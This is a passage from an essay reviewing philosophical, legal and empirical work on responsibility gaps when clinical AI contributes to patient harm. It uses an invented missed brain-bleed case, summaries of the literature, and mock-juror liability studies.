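In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) apply these ideas to a "digital tumour board". A traditional tumour board is a meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The digital version is a neural network, trained on doctors' past decisions, that scores the treatment options for a patient with breast cancer. Suppose it recommends surgery when radiotherapy would have been safer, and the patient is harmed.

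Bleher and Braun describe three ways responsibility becomes diffuse. Causally, investigators may be unable to tell whether an error came from the training data, the network or the way the doctor used it. Morally, responsibility might now lie with the developers and the hospital as well as the doctor, who may have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the system had always been right before. Legally, a German patient might have a claim against the attending doctor, the medical director, the hospital or all of them, depending on their contracts.

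Jiang and Naumov formally define diffusion as two or more people being responsible, whereas Bleher and Braun use the term when several people could be responsible and nobody has settled who is. Bleher and Braun think a gap follows only if hospitals manage this uncertainty badly, so their article gives limited support to Matthias's argument.

A tumour board could make it clear who is responsible by letting a single doctor decide, but the other specialists would then have no say in the decision. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees about a type of group decision in which members judge the options separately against several criteria. If such a procedure has no responsibility gaps and does not fragment responsibility among its members, one member must be a dictator who determines the result.

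*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) makes a more direct case for gaps. A "black box" is a system whose inner workings even its programmers cannot interpret. In the paper's main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a black-box system that is usually more accurate than he is classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the software, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement, which was correct.

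Suppose that when a radiologist and the software disagree, the software is right four times in five. In 100 disagreements, a radiologist who always defers makes 20 mistakes, and one who never defers makes 80. Always deferring is the better policy, but 20 patients would have been better served by the radiologist's own judgement.

Lang and colleagues identify four gaps in such cases. They start from the principle that a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it, and argue that black-box software may make some of a clinician's normal duties impossible:

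- An anticipatory gap arises because no one can tell which patients the software will fail. Nobody can then step in to protect them.
- An explanatory gap arises because no one can say how the software reached its result. This may violate the patient's right to informed consent, if consent includes an explanation on request.
- A retrospective accountability gap arises when no one is responsible for the harm afterwards, so an injured patient may have nobody to seek redress from.
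- A corrective gap arises because no one can find the cause of the error and make sure that it does not happen again. Lang and colleagues think hospitals owe this to past victims as well as future patients. After a New York hospital wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy in 2012 and he died of sepsis, it introduced new checks before discharge, which they see partly as a way of making amends to his family.

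The corrective gap seems overstated. A developer who cannot say why a network missed one thin bleed can still train it on more thin bleeds and measure whether it now finds more of them. Lang and colleagues also accept that the radiologist keeps whatever responsibility falls outside the gaps, and propose that clinicians and developers voluntarily share the rest.

### What the argument shows about the missed bleed

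The deferring radiologist is the best example for defenders of the responsibility gap, because he seems to have acted well. The example applies to the missed brain bleed if we change that invented case so that the radiologist notices a faint line along the falx and thinks it as likely as not to be blood. She then sees that the software has not flagged the scan. Since only three of every 944 clear results are wrong, she defers to the software and reports no bleeding.

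This would have been a mistake, because the figure of three in 944 describes all unflagged scans, and most of those look normal. If the chance of a bleed was 50% before she checked the software, then with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the chance after a clear result is

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 9%.

If the software finds only half of faint bleeds like this one, the chance is about 34%. Either figure is far too high to send a man home without asking a colleague to look. In this version she is at fault, so there is no responsibility gap.

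A gap would arise only if the software were more reliable than radiologists on faint lines in particular. Suppose good tests had shown this, and asking a colleague would not have helped. Suppose also that the developer used plenty of thin bleeds in training, the vendor tested its update, the committee had sound reasons for its threshold and the manager allowed enough time. The radiologist follows the hospital's policy and defers to the software, which is wrong, and the man is paralysed. No one has done anything wrong, although he would probably have been treated if she had relied on her own judgement.

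This shows that clinical AI can contribute to a serious injury for which no one is blameworthy. Learning in use need not be the reason, since the software in this version could be locked. Someone can also still be answerable, because the committee could explain to the family why it told radiologists to defer and what the tests had found.

In the original case, the argument supports an even weaker conclusion, that no one is to blame for not knowing that the software would miss this particular bleed. The manager may still be at fault for the quota, and the vendor for the update.

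A partial gap may remain. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, a gap exists when theories assign people less responsibility than strong intuitions require. A slightly tight quota and a poorly tested update may seem too minor to account for a man's paralysis. But Thompson made the same point about oil spills and banking collapses.

### Recent work, and agents that act without review

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, restates Matthias's argument for medical AI without deciding whether it succeeds. He focuses more on what doctors owe their patients, using Maximilian Kiener's distinction between blame and answerability. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own is not to blame, but he owes the family an explanation because drivers have an obligation not to hit people. According to Kiener, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that happened to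 be behind it owes no explanation. On this view, a radiologist who reasonably deferred to software would, like the driver, owe an explanation without being to blame, since protecting patients from harm is part of her job.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue more directly that there is a gap in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*. They argue that when clinicians rely on opaque algorithms they cannot verify, it becomes unclear whether the clinicians or the developers are responsible. This is a weaker claim than Matthias's, because it can be unclear who is responsible even when someone is. They also think a clinician fails in her professional duty if she refuses, without good reason, to use a tool that reduces errors. A radiologist could then be at fault for ignoring the software, but also have to answer for results she cannot check if she uses it.

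*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* finds a similar tension in professional guidance, which holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI even when they cannot realistically question its output. The research literature mostly agrees with this guidance. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 13 papers held that the clinician remains responsible, while only two pointed out that vendors, developers and others increasingly influence the decision.

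Giubilini discusses only cases in which a human makes the final decision, but AI agents may act without a human decision. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that the usual practice of holding the operator responsible fails when there is no operator. Its example is an agent that trades shares through bank accounts it controls and causes harm, but has no identifiable owner. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that even when an agent has a developer and a user, neither fully controls it, because its actions also depend on the tools it calls and the other agents it deals with. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about governing groups of humans and agents. Its axioms draw on the literature about responsibility gaps, so anyone who doubts that literature has reason to examine the axioms before accepting the theorem.

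If the invented hospital let an agent close every unflagged scan and send the discharge letters, no expert would check its work, as in Matthias's lung cancer example. But the agent would still have an owner, because someone at the hospital bought it, connected it to the patient records and can switch it off. The committee would also know roughly how many bleeds it was likely to miss, so approving it would be much like ordering artillery fire in Sparrow's example.

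A gap is more likely when an agent does something nobody thought to test. It might cancel a follow-up scan because a message from another hospital's agent implied the patient had already had one. No one would have an error rate for that, and each hospital could blame the other's agent. Both hospitals could still be asked why they let an agent act on such messages without review.

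## Arguments that there is no gap, or that it is not the real problem

Many critics of the idea of a responsibility gap start by asking why a hospital let software act without review. Some think that an honest answer will usually lead to a responsible person. Others accept that it sometimes won't, but think that this does little harm or that philosophers have misdescribed the problem.

### Tracing the harm to whoever chose the tool

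A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but she is still to blame for the crash because she was sober when she decided to drive to the bar. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". It follows a harm back from when a person lacked control to an earlier moment when she had it.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) and Johannes Himmelreich (2019) dispute the idea that a machine's unpredictability excuses the people who use it. Giubilini reports that Köhler, Roughley and Sauer treat an AI system's opacity as something people should consider when they decide whether to use it.

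*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar case with a driver who has epilepsy. She has a seizure at the wheel, loses control and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not have predicted that seizure or steered during it, but she knew she might have one, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and drove anyway. The chapter concludes that she is responsible for the injury, though she may not deserve punishment. In the same way, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians, and a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible if the weapon does. The chapter does not extend this to harms that nobody could have foreseen.

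Both examples depend on a choice that already looks wrong. Officers should not recruit children, and many people would think the driver reckless. If her doctor had cleared her to drive after years without a seizure, she would be much harder to blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing about a risk does not make someone responsible for what follows. A traveller knows she might be mugged on holiday, but if she takes sensible precautions, she is not responsible for the mugging. The comparison is imperfect, since the traveller risks only her own safety and there is a mugger to blame. Still, someone who knowingly takes a risk seems blameworthy for the result only if taking the risk was unreasonable.

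Hospital radiologists often do not choose the AI tools they use. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) describes how pressure to use one might build. A national body such as Britain's NICE advises that doctors may use the software, and the hospital buys it and expects them to use it. Their insurers expect it too, and patients ask for it. The doctors could still refuse, but they are much less free to do so than the company was to decide against selling the product.

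On this reply, tracing still works but leads to different parties. In the invented case, it leads past the radiologist to the committee and the vendor. The committee knew roughly how many bleeds the software would miss, so it is answerable for accepting that risk. Whether it is also blameworthy depends on whether the risk was worth taking.

The radiologist remains responsible for how she read the scan, though perhaps less so than if she had worked alone. The handbook chapter compares a soldier who uses a pistol to kill a suspect with one who orders a strike after a faulty drone has identified the wrong man. It suggests that most people would hold the second soldier less responsible, because the mistaken information came from the drone.

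Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also make a proposal that is harder on users. They argue that no entity should be free to act in society unless others can hold it responsible. A machine cannot be held responsible, so it may act only on a right that its user lends it, and the user is responsible for what it does. In a hospital, the effect of this proposal depends on who counts as the user. If it is the radiologist, she becomes responsible for a tool that she may have had no say in buying.

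Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, also hold that only humans can be responsible, because AI systems lack autonomy and sentience. They analyse this responsibility in terms of meaningful control and due diligence. They argue against fully automated systems in medicine, so they would presumably reject the arrangement in which software closes every unflagged scan.

### Opaque drugs and opaque doctors

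Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that AI creates a responsibility gap in medicine, partly because human decisions are opaque too. A doctor might take a patient's pain less seriously because of a bias she does not know she has. She could not explain her decision correctly, but people would still hold her responsible for it. Alex John London (2019) makes a related point about aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. People still held them responsible for their prescriptions.

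Smith and colleagues reply that a doctor can question a human adviser. If a colleague says that a faint line on a scan is blood, the radiologist can ask him why and look at the line with him. She cannot do this with software that provides no explanation for its results. When she disagrees with a result, she cannot tell whether she has caught a mistake or missed something that the software detected. Yet she will be at fault whether she follows a wrong result or rejects a right one.

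This reply weakens the comparison with drugs less than the comparison with colleagues, because nobody can question aspirin either. Doctors rely on aspirin because trials have shown what it does, and a radiologist could rely on locked software for the same reason. The comparison with drugs fails when the vendor updates the software, because the old test results may no longer apply, whereas a drug company cannot alter the tablets already in a hospital's cupboard.

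A doctor who follows software that is more accurate than she is can defend her decision on that ground. Lang and colleagues object that this defence assumes the accepted standard of care is good enough. That assumption does need defending, but the people who set the standard can defend it. There is still someone to question, so the objection does not establish a gap. Opaque software that nobody has tested properly is a harder case, because no one can say how far a doctor should trust it.

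### Accidents with nobody at fault

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, leaves open that gaps could exist and asks when they would. He defines a gap as a case in which no one is responsible for something an autonomous system did, and the system's autonomy is the reason. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is to blame for not trying to reduce the danger. So a gap can arise only where no one was careless or malicious.

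Königs thinks that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not clearly described a case of one. They need an example of conduct that is blameless when it leads an autonomous system to cause harm, but would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause the same harm.

There may be no responsibility gap in the version of the brain-bleed case where everyone takes proper care and the software is still wrong. If the hospital had instead used an equally reliable blood test and it had been wrong, no one would have been to blame either. The explanation seems to be that every test makes mistakes, whether or not it is autonomous, so on Königs's definition this is an accident and not a responsibility gap.

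Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would do little harm if they did exist. Gaps arise only when people have been careful, so he rejects the common worry that people who expect to escape blame will stop being careful. It would still be fair to blame careless people, punish them and make them pay for the damage.

This argument assumes that someone can find out who was careless. The radiologist's mistake is on a signed report, but evidence that the vendor skipped a test may exist only inside the company. The vendor then has less incentive to be careful, even though it would deserve blame. Königs sets aside the problem of many hands, which causes much of the difficulty in a hospital.

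Sparrow worried that a killing for which no one is responsible disrespects the dead. Königs answers that people can show respect in other ways, such as putting up a monument, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect. The handbook chapter similarly says that a funeral can honour a dead soldier whether or not anyone is punished. It adds that a programmer may be able to stop an error from recurring without anyone taking the blame. The paralysed man and his family would probably want something more practical than a ceremony. The hospital could give them an explanation, an apology and money for his care even if no one is to blame.

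Champagne (2025), in *'Responsibility' plus 'Gap' equals 'Problem'*, objects that it makes no sense to accept that gaps exist and remain indifferent to them, just as it makes no sense to speak of calamities that bother no one. This dispute is mostly about the word "gap". Königs notes that some philosophers define a gap as a case in which it is appropriate to hold someone responsible, and says that on this definition he would deny that gaps exist. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the more substantial objection that people who dismiss the gap underestimate how much AI strains existing ways of assigning responsibility, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke repeat it.

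### Too little control

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. A gap supposedly exists when blame is fitting but there is no one to blame. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone. But no one can have a reason to do something impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, there must be someone to blame, which contradicts the definition of a gap.

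The argument works against anyone who says that blame really is fitting in these cases. It does not refute the weaker claim that blame *seems* called for and no one meets the conditions for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do, however, offer three explanations of why it might seem that way:

- People may overlook an excuse. They move too quickly from the fact that something terrible happened to the conclusion that someone deserves blame.
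- People may look only at those closest to the harm. If a factory's safety officers fail to install a guard on a machine, the workers who run it may have an excuse when it injures someone, but the safety officers are indirectly to blame.
- People may treat the machine as a human being. Sparrow compares his aircraft to a human pilot, but a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, whom no one would prosecute.

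Radiologists would probably be angry with a human assistant who sorted the scans and overlooked the blood. That does not mean someone else must take the same amount of blame when software overlooks it.

In an earlier article, *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that the real problem is a "control gap", which a machine has when it has less control over what it does than it should. A drunk driver has a control gap too, because alcohol makes her slower to notice and act on reasons to brake. A machine cannot care about such reasons, but its makers can build it to behave as though it did. If they fail, the machine exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp say that someone has a duty to close the gap, for instance through safety engineering or meaningful human control.

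The update in the invented case may have created a gap of this kind. Suppose the software used to miss two bleeds in every 1,000 scans and now misses three. A hospital that does 12,000 head scans a year should expect its misses to rise from 24 to 36. But two yearly counts of that size typically differ by about eight through chance alone, and the hospital learns of a miss only if someone later finds the bleed, so it might take years to notice the change. The vendor could find it much sooner by comparing the two versions directly, which is a good reason to give the vendor the duty to check.

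Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think the control-gap view excuses people too easily. On that view, any harm that remains after the risk has fallen to an acceptable level is an accident. But an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does something wrong. This objection is weak when applied to software, which cannot do wrong in the way an employee can, but stronger when applied to the people behind the software. A vendor whose product is safer than its competitors' would still be at fault for shipping an untested update.

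Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could accept this, since they agree that designers, manufacturers and regulators can be indirectly to blame. Their view is mainly about priorities. A hospital can use it to decide what to fix, but a family that wants to know why the man went home still needs someone to explain.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Other philosophers accept, at least for the sake of argument, that there are gaps, but think people can fill them. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior military officer should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of holding the post. They called this a "blank check". Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call it a form of scapegoating. Blame implies fault, and an officer who has done nothing wrong does not become guilty by agreeing to take the blame.

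Answerability is easier to take on. Kiener argued in 2022 that a person can make herself answerable for a harm by saying that she is, much as a patient gives permission by consenting. If the hospital's medical director tells the family that she will answer for what happened, she owes them an explanation that she may not have owed before. But someone has to volunteer, and she has to know enough to give a useful answer, which will be difficult if the vendor has not told her about the update.

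More recently, Kiener has argued in *AI and Responsibility* that such cases have too many responsible people rather than too few. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did everything she should have done. He borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, a lorry driver who blamelessly kills a child can no longer prevent the death, but he can explain himself to the parents, and it would be callous to shrug it off as bad luck.

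One of Kiener's examples is a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol wrote software that sometimes mistakes a short break in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that both people are answerable, and that neither is less answerable because the other is too. Someone whose faulty backup system never activated would not be answerable, because it did not contribute to the crash.

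By this test, the developer, the vendor, the committee, the manager and the radiologist each owe the man's family an answer, provided that each had a duty to guard against missed bleeds. They owe it even in the version where no one was at fault, so many people can be answerable when no one is to blame. The practical risk is that each will leave the explaining to the others. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke raise this problem for any view that spreads responsibility widely, because when everyone is responsible, perhaps no one will be held to account.

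Trystan Goetze (2022) puts more of the burden on designers. Goetze argues that they are morally entangled with what their systems do, somewhat as parents are with what their children do, and should take responsibility for it even when they are not to blame. For the invented developer, this might mean contacting the hospital about the missed bleed before anyone takes legal action. This is an attractive idea of professional conduct, but it may not persuade a developer who rejects it, since Goetze does not claim that the developer did anything wrong.

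Danaher (2022) thinks that people should sometimes welcome a gap when they face tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. For example, an intensive care unit might have one free bed and two patients who will probably die without it. The doctor can choose and accept responsibility for the choice, which Danaher calls "responsibilisation", but this can be a heavy burden. If the doctor left the choice to a machine, no one would have to bear that burden.

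Handing over the choice may not achieve this. Someone has to decide what the machine should take into account, such as the patients' ages or their chances of recovery, and that person faces the tragic choice in a more general form. Danaher's argument also doesn't help much with the missed bleed, which was a mistake and not a choice between two losses. It applies better to the alert threshold, where every option had a drawback, but the committee made that choice before the software ran.

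Language-model advisers may create a different kind of gap. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a person who makes a statement or a promise takes on a commitment to the listener, while a chatbot that produces the same words does not. It also argues that treating the chatbot as someone's proxy does not solve this, and that existing arguments against responsibility gaps do not apply. If a chatbot tells a patient that a scan is normal, tracing can identify who installed the chatbot, but that person has not necessarily assured the patient of anything. A doctor who reads and signs a letter drafted by a language model avoids the problem, because the letter's statements become hers.

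### What doctors and software companies owe patients

Giubilini uses the dispute to ask what doctors owed their patients before AI. People who deny the gap often say that a doctor who follows faulty software must still explain herself, which assumes that a doctor's responsibility is mainly answerability. People who insist on a gap even when the software is more accurate than any doctor must think that patients are entitled to more than the best available odds of a correct diagnosis. They may believe in a minimum standard of accuracy, or think that doctors should spend more time on each diagnosis. The duty would then fall partly on the health system, because doctors rarely control how much time they have.

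The radiologist's quota is an example. If the hospital owes each patient a careful reading by a person, accurate software does not fulfil that duty, and five minutes may be too little however good the software is. If the hospital owes only the most accurate result it can provide, the quota might be acceptable.

Giubilini also shows that a person can be to blame without being answerable, the reverse of the lorry driver's position. A doctor might refuse on moral grounds to perform a late abortion that the law does not permit. Someone who thinks the refusal wrong may blame him, but he owes the patient no professional explanation, because he had no professional duty to perform the abortion.

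Smith and colleagues focus more on software companies. They argue that a company that designs a product to influence decisions about patients should accept a duty of care towards those patients, as a clinician does. The company is then responsible for harm if it acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. Companies freely choose to sell medical software. They cannot foresee each error, but they can foresee that some will occur and that busy clinicians will miss some of them.

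Smith and colleagues' main example is a real program, never used on patients, that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its training data came from hospitals that usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Because of that treatment, these patients died less often than others, so the program learned to rate asthma as a sign of low risk. A clinician who trusted it might have sent an asthmatic patient home. They think the clinician and the company would share responsibility for the outcome, since a clinician should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

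Smith and colleagues do not think that a company transfers all of its responsibility to users by warning them to check every result. The company sells the software because it can do things that clinicians cannot, so it can hardly expect clinicians to catch all of the software's errors. Part of their argument assumes that the software keeps learning in use, which is not true of a locked bleed detector, but their point about foreseeable mistakes also applies to locked software.

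They are less clear about which people inside the company are responsible. They consider regulating engineers as a profession, but concede that it would be nearly impossible to work out which engineers had contributed to a bad recommendation. They therefore treat the company as a group and want it to share responsibility, and the costs of harm, with clinicians and hospitals. Thompson would ask for names. In the invented case, it may be impossible to say which engineer caused the software to miss the bleed, but some people can probably be named, such as whoever approved the release of the update.

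### Blame that lands on the wrong person

Matthias feared that no one would be responsible, but the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) describes nearly the opposite danger, that people will blame whoever was nearest. She uses "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers.

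One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. They made serious errors, which received much of the attention afterwards. But pilots on highly automated planes get little practice at flying by hand, and these pilots had to take over when flying was hardest.

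Smith and colleagues think that clinicians are in a similar position. They quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson, the company's system for recommending treatments, did not make decisions for doctors. If the doctor always makes the decision, the company can say that the doctor is responsible for every mistake. The hospital usually pays any compensation, but Smith and colleagues argue that a lawsuit can still damage a doctor's career and wellbeing. They add that a company with no liability has little reason to make its product safer than it needs to be to sell.

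Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) make the legal version of the argument. They warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who absorb legal liability for an AI system's faults without sufficiently understanding or controlling it. They argue that the usual way of using AI reduces the clinician to a final check on its recommendations but leaves her legally accountable for the decision. How courts actually divide liability is a separate question.

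Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps can exist together, because a gap is a shortage of people who deserve blame, while a crumple zone concerns whom people blame in practice. If nobody is culpable for a harm but the family, the press or the hospital wants a culprit, the radiologist is an obvious choice because her name is on the report. Someone who looked only at the disciplinary record might conclude that there was no gap, when the hospital had disciplined her unfairly.

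Holding someone responsible therefore does not make her responsible in every sense. A hospital policy can state that the clinician is responsible for every decision she makes with AI, and this may settle who must attend the inquiry or whose licence is at risk, but it cannot make her blameworthy if she did nothing wrong. The manager may be at fault for the quota even if no one ever mentions it. TU Delft's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes experiments in which people blamed drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, and argues that a driver's responsibility should match her ability to control the car.

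But not everyone who takes the blame is a victim of a moral crumple zone. The radiologist in the original case may have been careless. Blaming her would be unfair if she also took the manager's and the vendor's share of the blame, or if the inquiry stopped once it had found her mistake.

### The missed bleed under each view

The views differ less about the original case than about the version in which everyone takes proper care and the software is still wrong:

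| View | Original case | Everyone takes proper care |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | The committee, vendor and manager are responsible for the risks they chose, and the radiologist for her reading | The committee is responsible for the risk, but was right to take it |
| Opacity is nothing new | The radiologist is judged like one who relied on any other test | She has a good explanation for deferring |
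| No fault, no gap | Whoever was careless is to blame | It was an accident |
| Control gap | The vendor should have checked whether the update made the software too risky | There is no gap if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Strict answerability | All five parties owe the family an answer | All five still owe one |
| Taking responsibility | People already at fault should admit it | Someone should volunteer to answer |
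| Shared responsibility with the company | The vendor shares responsibility with the radiologist and the hospital | The vendor shares the costs, but is not to blame |
| Moral crumple zone | The radiologist may take other people's share of the blame | She may take blame that no one deserves |

Several of the disagreements are about facts, and evidence could in principle settle them:

- whether radiologists are free to ignore the software, or to refuse to use it;
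- whether they can catch its mistakes when they have the scan in front of them;
- whether the vendor tested the update on faint bleeds;
- whether companies become less careful when they expect to escape blame;
- whether blame really does fall mainly on clinicians.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because they are about what "responsible" means. Kiener says the blameless lorry driver is answerable for the child's death, while Shoemaker says he is not, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made. Königs and Champagne likewise disagree partly about whether a "gap" has to be bad.

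*Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility, not from advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the term with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) doubts that "responsibility" is a good tool for analysing these problems at all. This doubt seems excessive for hospitals, where boards and courts will keep using the word, but it is a good reason to specify each time whether the word means blame, an explanation or compensation.

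A few disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and on what the words mean. The committee and a group of patients could agree that the software misses three bleeds in every 1,000 scans, and on what "responsible" means, but still disagree about whether three is too many.

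## How mock jurors and the public assign blame

Several research teams have tested whether blame falls mainly on clinicians by asking members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases. Each participant reads a short story, or vignette, in which a patient comes to harm after a doctor has used AI. The researchers change a detail or two between groups of participants and compare the verdicts.

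### A dose of chemotherapy

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran what they believed was the first experiment of this kind. In March 2020 they gave about 2,000 US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A program called Oncology-AI recommends either the standard dose of a drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as large. Her doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. The treatment harms her in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability.

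Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unusual advice from AI would be easier to sue. The ratings, from the 1,356 people who passed the comprehension checks, do not bear this out. Doctors who accepted the nonstandard advice scored 5.09, and those who rejected it scored 4.55. Rejecting standard advice was much worse: it scored 3.87, against 5.77 for accepting it. The pattern is easier to see with the ratings sorted by the dose the patient received:

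| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor went against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Agreeing with the software raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. The larger effect of agreeing with the software is surprising, because malpractice law has traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors normally do.

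The result is hard to interpret, however, because every patient in the story comes to harm. In hindsight, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice therefore seems to have rejected good advice, and participants may have penalised her for that, whatever the advice's source. A version in which a human colleague recommended the dose would have helped to show whether it mattered that the advice came from an AI, but the experiment did not include one.

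Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with the same story. Their 1,202 US adults, surveyed in 2023, ranked the four decisions in the same order, but agreement with the AI added only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. The team also surveyed 248 doctors at German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. These doctors were about two-thirds of a point more lenient than the US public and rated accepting either dose at about 6. German adults without medical training were slightly harsher than Americans. A patient's family and the expert who advises the court may therefore judge the same decision quite differently.

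### Two missed diagnoses

A radiologist who misses a bleed does not know that she has made a mistake, unlike a clinician who deliberately rejects a recommendation. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied missed findings in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults without selecting for medical knowledge. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. In each story a radiologist faces a lawsuit, and participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff, the patient or family who sued.

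Each group had five versions of its story. One did not mention AI. In two, the software also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, the software found it. Some participants also learned how often the software was wrong.

| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
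| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors were clearly harsher on a radiologist who missed a bleed that the software had found than on one who worked without software. Bernstein calls this effect an "AI penalty". When the software missed the bleed too, jurors were slightly more lenient than with no AI, but the difference was small enough to be chance. These results suggest that a radiologist can be worse off in court if software caught what she missed, and that it helps her little if the software made the same mistake.

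Part of this penalty may be fair, because a missed bleed is harder to excuse when the AI flagged it. How much harder depends on how often the AI's flags are right, which participants had to guess if they were told nothing about its errors. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and assume it is always correct.

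Telling mock jurors the AI's error rate removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. When they were told that the false discovery rate was 50%, the share siding with the plaintiff fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not reliably different from the share with no AI. The effect was weaker in the cancer case. Each cancer group had about 136 people, so differences of six or seven points could easily be chance.

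A false discovery rate of 50% is ordinary for bleed detectors. The invented hospital's rate was 52%, and the remote-reading service's was about 79%. At the pooled accuracy that Alhasan and colleagues report for commercial products, half of all flags would be wrong if about one scan in 20 showed a bleed. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested an older version of one product on 844 emergency scans in Denmark, and 203 of its 258 flags were wrong. A first-year trainee who read the same scans reported 132 bleeds and was wrong on 72 of them, or 55%.

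It is less clear why the error rates made people more lenient. Participants may have reasoned that a high false discovery rate gave the radiologist a reason to dismiss a flag, and that a low false omission rate gave her a reason to rely on the software when it flagged nothing. Bernstein's team suggests a simpler explanation: any mention of the software's mistakes reminds people that competent readers make mistakes too. If so, even a false discovery rate of 5% might have helped the radiologist, although dismissing a flag that is right 19 times in 20 would be much harder to defend. The experiment used only one value for each rate, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

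A flag that is wrong half the time is still a serious warning, but participants who knew the 50% figure judged the radiologist about as they would have if she had used no software. That may be too generous if she only glanced at the scan. But a careful radiologist must still dismiss about half of these flags, so dismissing one is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

In the original invented case, the software did not flag the scan, so the closest match is the set of versions in which the AI missed the bleed. Results from those versions suggest that about half of a jury pool would side with the radiologist, or about two-thirds if jurors learned that the software's all-clear results are rarely wrong.

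### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

In a follow-up published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein's group asked whether the order of work matters. In its scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a bleed much worse, so they first order a CT scan. The software correctly flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist reports no bleeding, and the patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

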